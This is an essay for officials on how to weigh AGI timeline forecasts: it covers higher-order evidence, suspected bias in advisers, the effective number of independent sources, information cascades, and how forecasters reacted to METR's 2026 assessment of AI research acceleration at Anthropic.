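Forecasting records are so little help in predicting when AGI will arrive that people often attack each other's motives instead. They accuse company leaders of having something to sell, safety researchers of scaring themselves, professors of falling behind, and superforecasters of always predicting that nothing will happen. These accusations are higher-order evidence, which means they concern how well someone has judged the facts about AI rather than the facts themselves. An official needs to know how much such an accusation should change a forecast and which accusations anyone has checked.

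### The doctor with impaired judgement

The philosopher David Christensen's 2010 paper *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns that his reasoning is probably impaired because he has gone 36 hours without sleep. In other versions of the case, the cause is a drug that distorts people's reasoning without their noticing. The doctor now has a reason to think he misread the symptoms, however clear they still seem, even though he has learned nothing new about the patient. Suppose he was 95% sure of appendicitis, and doctors in his condition get such diagnoses right 60% of the time.

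Christensen thinks the doctor should set aside his own reading of the symptoms and ask how often a doctor in his state is right. That lowers his confidence to about 60% until someone rechecks the case. But if the drug has not affected him, he is giving up a conclusion that the symptoms fully support.

Michael Titelbaum, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson are among the philosophers who would let a doctor who had read the symptoms correctly stay 95% confident. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, trace Titelbaum's version to the idea that reasoning alone can establish what a body of evidence supports, so information about the reasoner can't overturn it. But a doctor whose reasoning the drug has badly impaired feels just as sure, and this advice doesn't help him find out whether he read the symptoms correctly.

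He could also hold both judgements, staying 95% sure of appendicitis while believing that the symptoms probably don't justify that confidence. Each judgement fits the evidence for it, but Sophie Horowitz, another philosopher, objects that such a doctor would have to attribute a correct diagnosis to luck. He would also be ready to operate on evidence that he himself considers too weak.

The official is in the patient's position. A patient who can't read the symptoms can't use the advice to believe whatever the symptoms support. The patient has only the doctor's word, which is now weaker evidence. So an outsider should lower their confidence even if Titelbaum is right about what the doctor should do.

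It is easy to lower your confidence in a claim too far after learning that its source may be biased. Chen and Worsnip imagine a voter who is sure that a Democrat will win the 2024 US election, until a friend shows her that she has a long record of wishful thinking about politics. Her record isn't evidence that the Republican will win. They compare one account of such cases to learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. The lamp isn't evidence about the color of the paint, but the wall's appearance is no longer much of a reason to think it's red. Similarly, an AI executive's shares in the company aren't evidence that AGI is far off. An official who decided to ignore the executive completely should only return to what they would have believed if the executive had said nothing.

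### Whether disagreement is itself a sign of error

Many philosophers treat disagreement as higher-order evidence too. Chen and Worsnip reconstruct their argument as follows. If two peers with the same evidence disagree, and that evidence justifies only one opinion, at least one of them has misjudged it. Both are equally likely to have made the mistake, so each should see at least a 50% chance that they have misjudged the evidence themselves.

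The conclusion follows only if all of those assumptions hold. AGI forecasters don't share the same evidence, since some have used systems that others haven't. It is also doubtful that the evidence justifies only one date. A safety researcher and a superforecaster could therefore disagree by decades without either having reasoned badly.

Chen and Worsnip argue that disagreement also counts in a simpler way, as testimony. If a generally reliable person believes something, that is some evidence that it's true, just as a reliable instrument's reading is. This holds even if the two people aren't peers, have different evidence or have made no mistakes. So an official who is convinced that one adviser has reasoned perfectly should still give some weight to another who disagrees, because the second adviser may know something the first doesn't. Suspected bias makes an adviser's opinion less reliable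 as evidence, but rarely makes it useless.

### What company leaders want and what they see

The commercial motive is well documented. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the industry's name for AI that helps create better versions of itself. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference that RSI is a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. Anyone raising money on that thesis benefits if investors believe it.

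Sekhon also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes automated AI research as a reason to develop ways of slowing down. The same forecast can therefore serve as a sales pitch and as a warning. People often find the warning more believable, because a company that asks for a slowdown seems to be speaking against its own interest. But 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese news portal's article about a rumoured breakthrough at Google, reports that critics suspect the large companies of wanting a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals and open-source projects can't.

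The article contains no evidence that any company has this motive. This conjecture also shows how easily people can find a selfish reason for anything a company says. If leaders would predict rapid progress whether they wanted investment or regulation, their prediction is weak evidence of rapid progress, but it isn't evidence of slow progress.

The evidence is better for an honest bias in how people judge AI's effect on their own work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. It then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI had tripled their speed but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on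 two or more measures. METR could find public work by two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies. But those companies also rely on self-reports. METR notes that Anthropic asked fewer than 20 people about the effects of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack about Mythos. A leader's claim that AI is speeding up the company's research may partly reflect the impressions of enthusiastic staff, even if those staff are sincere.

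However, people inside AI companies can try new systems months before anyone else, and trying them can change a person's mind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Some insiders are surprised too. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who has spent three years measuring what AI can do, commented alongside *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace had been a shock to him.

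Still, Karpathy is one person, and METR's experiment shows that first impressions of a coding tool can be much too favourable. Early access should help most with questions about the next year or so, but it reveals little about whether progress will continue for the decade after that. The 1,171 signatories also selected themselves, and an employee who thought AGI was decades away would have had little reason to sign. Nobody has published how many of their colleagues saw the statement and declined.

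### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Insiders don't always agree with one another, or even with their own company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

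The two statements may both be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Such help needn't make the whole process faster. Suppose a new model takes 25% more work than the last, and people hand a fifth of the work to AI. They then have as much left to do as before, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. AI would then be a major factor in keeping up the pace of development without accelerating it.

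The interview also came at least four weeks after the report, so the situation could have changed in between. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these releases don't prove that it did. Faisal describes the models as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several of those without its research having sped up.

The audiences also differed. Kavukcuoglu was speaking to the *Financial Times*, which investors read. The October finding comes from a risk assessment of Google's own model, and a company about to release a model would presumably like it to do well in such an assessment. Nobody has shown that either motive affected what Google or Kavukcuoglu said, but the official can allow for both.

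Suppose the official starts at even odds on whether AI has greatly sped up DeepMind's research. Kavukcuoglu might call AI a major factor 90% of the time if it had and, because he has products to promote, 60% of the time if it hadn't. His interview then multiplies the odds by 1.5. Suppose also that the company would report no significant acceleration 30% of the time if there had been a large one, and 90% of the time if there hadn't. Its report then divides the odds by three. Together the two statements leave the odds at 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of a large speed-up.

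That calculation allows for Kavukcuoglu's motive but not Google's. If the official thinks that Google would have reported no acceleration 60% of the time even after a large one, Google's report divides the odds by only 1.5. The two statements now cancel out, and the official is back at 50%. All these percentages are guesses, but the example shows that suspecting only one of the speakers would have determined the official's conclusion.

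An official can get around the problem by finding someone who has inside access but no stake in the company, such as the METR staff who spent three months at Anthropic.

### How people come to be safety researchers

People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to work on making it safe. Suppose 1,000 graduates read the same evidence, and 100 of them conclude that AGI will arrive within ten years. Thirty of those 100 go into safety research, along with 18 of the other 900. The field then has 48 members, of whom 63% expect AGI within ten years, compared with 10% of everyone who read the evidence. Everyone in this example was careful and honest, but the field mostly attracted people who already expected AGI within ten years, so we can learn very little about the evidence from its majority view.

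We can only guess how strong this effect is, because nobody has recorded what people believed before they chose their careers. The available data are consistent with it but don't prove it. Grace and colleagues report that researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Those researchers may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried, or they may have become worried as a result.

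They also cite estimates that different groups gave in 2022 of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among superforecasters. We would expect this order if people choose their field according to how worried they are. But there were only 15 specialists in existential risk, and the margins of error for the three expert groups overlap, so the order of those three could be due to chance. The estimates are also about extinction, and people's predicted dates for AGI may not follow the same pattern.

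The same selection effect could operate in universities, though this too is a guess. An academic who became convinced that AGI was close might well have left for a company, making the remaining professors more sceptical on average.

### Who answers the AI Impacts survey

For published researchers, there are actual tests. As well as paying respondents, AI Impacts sent at least four reminders about the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AGI would have less reason to respond than if it had mentioned AGI. (The emails did link to earlier surveys, which would have given the subject away to anyone who looked.)

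Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither gap would matter much unless these groups expected AGI at different times, and most of the characteristics the team checked had no statistically significant link with people's answers.

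Region was one exception. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. About four in ten of those who answered the question had studied in Asia, so a rough correction would make the average date less than a year earlier.

These comparisons can't show whether people responded because they had strong opinions about AGI, so AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to its timing. Only 7.6% answered "a great deal". Even if their probabilities were all 40 percentage points higher than everyone else's, leaving them out would lower the average by just three points. People can have strong opinions about a subject without having thought about it much, but it seems unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the survey.

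The 7.6% figure is less reassuring about the quality of the answers, since more than nine in ten respondents had not thought a great deal about the question. In addition, 206 of about 2,750 people gave at least one set of answers in which the chance of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible, and AI Impacts excluded those answers.

People often complain that academics lack access to the best models, which is true of unreleased models. It is unknown whether this makes the dates they forecast too late. Experience within the field doesn't appear to matter much, because neither years worked in AI nor citation count had a significant effect on people's forecast dates, though some of the groups compared had only about 50 members.

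Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both also support work on the dangers of AI. This funding is a possible source of bias, just as pay is for company staff. AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and published its questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can look for signs of the funders' influence.

### Superforecasters and base rates

Critics argue that superforecasters fail to recognise the potential of a technology with no precedent because they rely on base rates, which are how often something has happened in similar cases. It is well documented that superforecasters have underestimated AI and that sceptics in the eight-week collaboration assumed the world usually changes slowly, but nobody has shown that relying on base rates caused the errors.

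The way people become superforecasters could have a selection effect similar to the one among safety researchers. Most tournament questions cover short periods in which nothing dramatic happens. Someone who kept predicting upheaval would have lost points and never become a superforecaster, even if they were right about the following thirty years. But superforecasters' median date for AGI is three years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, which would be unlikely if superforecasters as a group refused to expect radical change.

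Forecasters who use base rates also have to choose which past cases to compare AGI with. No past invention has taken over nearly all human work, which suggests a very low probability of AGI in any given decade. But experts have expected various AI tests to last for years, and AI systems passed most of them early, which suggests a higher probability. A superforecaster who cites a base rate should be able to explain why they chose those cases.

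### Which field AGI forecasting belongs to

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who pass judgement on a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to judge well. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize for chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, to the dismay of medical specialists. Critics on all sides of the AGI debate accuse experts of this, saying that engineers don't understand the economy or that economists don't understand the engineering.

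The accusation would count against one group in particular only if AGI forecasting belonged to another group. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence and skills from several fields, and the date of AGI is surely such a question. Grace and colleagues list some of the relevant methods, including extrapolating trends, comparing similar past events, testing current systems and building economic models, and few people are good at all of them.

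AGI forecasts can differ by centuries depending on the method, so an expert who stays strictly within one discipline may adopt the date its methods produce. Among the formal models that Grace and colleagues cite, one that uses the human brain as a yardstick for computing power has a median of 2052, one based on copying a whole brain in software has a median of 2064, and one based on research insights gives a date after 3000.

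Everyone who gives a date makes some claim outside their expertise, so the official can't use the charge of trespassing to choose between groups. The charge is more useful for checking the steps of one adviser's argument. Suppose a company researcher predicts that AI will be able to do most accounting work by 2028, and that half of all accountants will have lost their jobs by 2030. The first claim is mostly about AI, but the second depends on hiring, contracts and professional licensing, which a labour ministry probably understands better than the researcher does.

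### Correcting for a bias of unknown size

Officials often have a good idea of which way an adviser leans but not of how far, so they can consider several possible sizes for the bias. In an invented example, an official has three forecasts for AGI by a given year: 60% from someone at an AI company, 20% from an academic and 10% from a superforecaster. The official suspects that the company adviser's position has pushed the forecast up, and thinks there is a 25% chance that it had no effect, a 50% chance that it doubled the odds and a 25% chance that it quadrupled them.

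| Effect on the odds | Chance of this effect | Forecast with the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 60% |
| Doubled | 50% | 43% |
| Quadrupled | 25% | 27% |

A forecast of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Halving them gives 0.75 to 1, or 43%, and halving them again gives 27%. Averaging the three results, weighted by how likely each is, gives a corrected forecast of 43%. Someone much more suspicious, who thought the odds might be inflated by a factor of 4 or even 16, would arrive at 31%, which is still well above the academic's forecast.

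The official also suspects that the superforecaster is too inclined to predict that nothing will happen. Applying the same three factors in the other direction raises the superforecaster's 10% to 19%. The academic's 20% stays the same because there is no bias in a particular direction to correct for.

The simple average of the three uncorrected forecasts is 30%. Correcting only the company adviser's forecast lowers the average to 24%, while correcting only the superforecaster's raises it to 33%. Correcting both gives about 27.5%. An official who looks for bias on only one side therefore gets 24% or 33% without having learned anything about AI. To avoid this, anyone who raises a suspicion about one adviser should ask what the equivalent suspicion about the others would be.

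Correcting for bias can also count the same fault twice, because an adviser's forecasting record already reflects any bias they had at the time. If the official has given company leaders less weight because their predictions tend to come true late, a further discount is justified only for bias that wouldn't have shown up in those predictions.

Advisers may already have made the correction themselves. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier experiment and adjusted their answers to be more accurate, but it admits that they may have overcorrected. An adviser who has spent years hearing that people in the industry exaggerate could have done the same, so the official should ask whether they have before applying a discount.

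Officials have interests of their own. A late date for AGI would suit a ministry that has just finished a ten-year training plan, while a ministry seeking a bigger budget might prefer an early date. These interests may distort how officials judge other people's biases without their noticing. One precaution is to write down the direction and likely size of each adviser's bias before seeing any forecasts.

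## Counting how many independent sources there are

Suppose that ten of the official's advisers expect AGI by 2030 and two expect it after 2050. If nine of the ten formed their view by reading the tenth, the official has heard at most three independent opinions, and only one of them is that AGI will arrive by 2030. The count of ten against two can therefore mislead the official even after a correction for bias.

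### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who hears a claim from the guru and then from a thousand followers has still heard only one opinion. The same thing can happen when a small elite sets the views of a whole field, or when people pass on a rumour without access to the facts behind it.

Philosophers on both sides of the debate about peer disagreement accept this. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Adam Elga, who finds the principle "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly, from the opposing side, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

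The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that followers differ in how they come to agree with someone. Barnett illustrates this with a student who can't solve a problem in a logic exam and peeks at three classmates, all equally good at logic. Anna has one answer. Beth and Chad have the other, but Chad copied his from Beth. On Lackey's view, if Chad checked Beth's working, their answer has survived a test that Anna's hasn't. Even if he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is. And if he would have copied anybody, he wasn't thinking rationally about the problem, so we could ignore him without a special rule about dependence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also rejects Goldman's rule as a general truth, and argues that the formal case for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

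Barnett defends the rule with a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. Millions of people can tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one person, Dawn, can tell it from how the bird moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say that a bird is male and Dawn says it is female, the bird is equally likely to be either. Once you know what one of the millions thinks, you know what they all think, so the other opinions add no evidence.

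On Barnett's account, the value of agreement depends on how predictable it was. Suppose Beth and Chad each get five in six problems right, and every problem has two possible answers. Beth's answer alone gives odds of 5 to 1 that she is right, or an 83% chance. Chad's agreement multiplies those odds by the chance that he would agree if she were right, divided by the chance that he would agree if she were wrong.

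| How Chad works | Chance he agrees if Beth is right | Chance he agrees if Beth is wrong | Confidence once they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Copies, but catches half of her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Works alone | 83% | 17% | 96% |
| Never makes a mistake on the same problem as Beth | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Lackey is right about the Chad who checks, since he raises our confidence from 83% to 91%, and Goldman is right about the Chad who copies blindly. People with different skills tend to make different mistakes, and the bottom row is an extreme case of this. If a chip engineer and a labour economist both expect AGI by 2035, their agreement could be stronger evidence than agreement between two independent machine-learning researchers.

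The official can ask the same two questions about any adviser who was persuaded by someone else's argument. How likely was the adviser to accept the argument if it was good, and how likely if it was bad? An adviser who has publicly rejected several fashionable arguments adds a lot of evidence by accepting one, while someone who joined an organisation because of its founder's views on AGI, and now repeats them, adds very little.

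Reliable people can agree simply because they are right, so agreement doesn't prove dependence. Beth and Chad would give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time even if they had never met. Dependence can also vary by topic. An adviser who worked out her own view of chip supply but borrowed her view of algorithms from a colleague is an independent source only on chip supply.

Someone who surveys other people's forecasts and reports the most popular one will often be more accurate than any individual forecaster, so an official who has time for only one source might well choose that person. But the report adds no new information for an official who has already read the forecasts it used.

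### The effective number of sources

Most advisers are partly dependent on one another, so it helps to estimate how many independent advisers would provide as much information as the group. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that this number is smaller than the size of the group, and that its upper limit tends to be surprisingly low.

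The simplest case has *n* equally accurate forecasters. Each one's error has variance σ², which measures how far off they typically are. The errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to the other's and 1 means that they always err together. When we average the forecasts, each of the *n* forecasters contributes σ² to the variance and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

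σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

If the forecasters were fully independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/*n*. The effective number of sources is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 30 sources | 300 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
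| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 300, nearly as large as LEAP's, is worth about 3.3 independent experts. The first 30 provide almost all of that. The second expert adds the equivalent of 0.54 independent experts, and the eleventh adds 0.05. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) is about the value of adding an expert whose errors are correlated with those of the experts you already have.

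Forecasters from different communities should make less similar mistakes than forecasters from the same one. Suppose two communities have 100 forecasters each, and the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.5 if they share a community and 0.2 if they don't. One community alone is worth about 2.0 independent sources. Doubling its size to 200 adds about 0.01 of a source, but adding the other community raises the total to about 2.8. Even four people, two from each community, are worth about 2.1 sources, which is more than 100 people from one community.

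An official with a week to consult people should therefore spend it finding advisers who are likely to be wrong for different reasons, and shouldn't give much weight to the size of a survey. A large sample has other uses, such as showing how much opinion varies within a field.

The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate. But a careless outsider may be less informative than a careful insider, even if the outsider's errors are uncorrelated with everyone else's.

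### Estimating the correlation

Nobody has measured ρ for AGI forecasts, and nobody can do so directly until AGI arrives. The best substitute is to measure it on questions that have already resolved. The effective number of sources is then the average squared error of the individual forecasters divided by the squared error of their average forecast, averaged over many questions.

For example, suppose 100 forecasters predict 20 test scores. An individual's squared error averages 400 (about 20 points off), and the squared error of the group's average forecast averages 200 (about 14 points off). The group is then as accurate as the average of 400/200 = 2 independent forecasters, which means that ρ is about 0.5. Anyone with LEAP's individual forecasts could make this calculation as its questions resolve. To find the correlation between two communities, they could check how often the communities'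 average forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress on all four outcomes, so their errors about benchmarks have a lot in common. It is less certain that they share errors about AGI, because people who agree about test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean.

An official can't treat wide disagreement within a community as proof that its members are independent, because estimating the correlation also requires outcomes. In the model above, the variance between forecasters is σ²(1 − ρ), so wide disagreement suggests a low correlation. On LEAP, the disagreement between panelists is about as large as the uncertainty each one reports. If their reported uncertainty matched their real errors, ρ would be close to zero, and the average of more than 330 experts would almost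 never be far off. But AI had already overtaken the panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro by the time the results came out, so the panelists' real errors must often be larger than they think, and they must share a good part of them.

Until someone does the measurement, the official has to guess, and I see no reason to guess a single number.

A correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 seems reasonable for people who read the same material, so even the largest group counts as 1.7 to 3.3 independent sources.

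### Who defers to whom

In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums where people often discuss AGI ranked the three people they deferred to most about its timing. Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written a long report that used the human brain as a yardstick for computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rest on similar assumptions and arguments.

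The survey is small and four years old, and anyone could answer it. It probably understates deference, because some of the less popular sources may themselves have deferred to the popular ones, and because having your own view carries prestige on these forums. One reader of the results wrote that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had indirectly influenced them even where they thought they had their own view. Respondents rarely named AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, which suggests that this community and the published researchers get their dates from partly different sources.

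People can also depend on each other without deferring to anyone, as the chicken experts do. Many AGI forecasts start from the same few measurements. LEAP asks its panelists to predict METR's measurements of task length, and the AI Futures Project also relies heavily on METR's work. The groups also share members and funders. When two forecasts extrapolate the same chart, an error in the chart will push both in the same direction, even if their authors have never read each other's work.

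### Cascades and independent impressions

Deference does the most damage when it is hidden. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2035, and forecasters announce in turn whether they expect it by then. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. The first two both say "before 2035". The third has evidence for a later date, but the two earlier forecasts outweigh it, so she also says "before 2035". Everyone after her is in the same position and gives the same answer, whatever their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

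A hundred people might end up agreeing on the evidence of only the first two. Suppose each person's own evidence independently has a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two are then both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so if they agree and everyone else follows them, there is a one in five chance that all hundred are wrong. Following the others is still reasonable, because it makes each person more likely to be right. But if everyone had reported what their own evidence suggested, about 67 would have been right, and the majority would almost certainly have been correct.

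Concern for reputation can produce the same result. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) studies experts who care how competent they look and so have an incentive to stick to what everyone already believes. It examines whether a decision-maker should let such experts exchange information before giving advice. Discussion helps experts correct each other's mistakes, but it also makes their answers more alike. An official can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting a written forecast from each adviser before they meet and another afterwards.

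The usual remedy for cascades is to report both your independent impression, meaning what you would believe from your own reading of the evidence, and what you believe after taking other people's views into account. The second should guide your own decisions, but other people should use the first when counting independent opinions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, recommends that people without time to form their own view say whose view they are using. They might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. Either answer is more useful than "median 2040" with no explanation of where the number came from.

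It is less clear whether people new to the subject should try to form their own impression. It could take them weeks, and the result will probably be worse than an expert's. Suppose a ministry's new analyst makes independent errors with four times the variance of an expert's. The analyst's impression is then worth a quarter of a source. Adding it to the community of 100 described earlier would still raise the community's value from 2.0 to about 2.2 sources, while another 100 members would hardly change it. To get the benefit, the official would have to give the analyst about 11% of the weight, far more than an equal share of about 1%.

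The gain also depends on the analyst being independent. Someone who spends those weeks reading the essays everyone else has read will mostly reproduce the community's view and add some mistakes. An analyst who starts from the ministry's own hiring data, or from the time it takes to build power stations, has a better chance of adding something new.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters shortened their AGI timelines within about two weeks of one another. Most were responding to the same document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. If they had shortened their timelines for separate reasons, the official would have had strong grounds to follow them.

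According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

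METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It based this estimate mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
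|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| What would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the bottom row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

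METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

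Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

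METR disclosed some other problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. These are reasons for some caution, but disclosing them suggests that METR wasn't trying to hide its weaknesses.

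### Who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project changed its estimate the most. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's report implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

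The several methods behind their new dates give similar answers. One method keeps only the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimates. Another extends a chart Anthropic published of how far it has automated its own research, and others use self-reports of how much AI speeds up people's work. Because the methods extrapolate differently, their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one choice of curve, but it shows much less about whether the starting figures are right.

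Cotra, whom many forum users deferred to in 2022, now works at METR, but she didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She worked out how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers' work to double the pace of overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on training compute. Algorithmic improvement in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she puts the current speedup in labour at about ten times.

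Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. This is a weak check because METR's own experiments have shown that people can badly overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra's acknowledgements also show how closely these forecasters are connected. She thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, which came out four days before their own update.

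Christiano and Patel also moved towards earlier dates that month. Three of the people most often named in the 2022 survey had now responded publicly to the same report in less than two weeks, so anyone who defers to all three has counted that report at least three times.

Others thought it was old news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes to his views and was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public August report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two times, and it thought a figure above two was plausible.

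Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. Erdil was even more sceptical when he spoke with Kokotajlo three weeks after the report came out.

### How many pieces of evidence this was

To count the evidence, the official can trace each statement back to the data behind it.

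| Source | What it rests on | What it adds on whether Anthropic has sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report and model documentation | Internal data | The original measurements |
| METR | The same data, interviews and redacted material | An outside reading that could have come out differently |
| Cotra | METR's public version | A rough consistency check |
| Lifland and colleagues | METR's estimates and Anthropic's charts | Very little |

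News coverage doesn't add an independent source. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but an official who read that after METR's summary was reading the same claim again. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published that day, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That conclusion draws on the same visit, so it isn't a separate source either.

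METR's reading deserves weight because METR could have disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. Still, METR relied on Anthropic's data, so an error in that data would mislead both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two together are worth 1.3 independent sources, and at 0.8 they are worth 1.1.

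Barnett's account also explains why informed people reacted so differently. How much a report adds depends on what the reader could already predict. Mowshowitz believed what the companies were saying about themselves, so he expected METR to confirm it and learned little when it did. Someone who had discounted those statements as marketing had good reason to change their mind when an outside group with access reached a similar figure. Both reactions can be reasonable, and how much the official should change their view depends on how far they trusted Anthropic in October.

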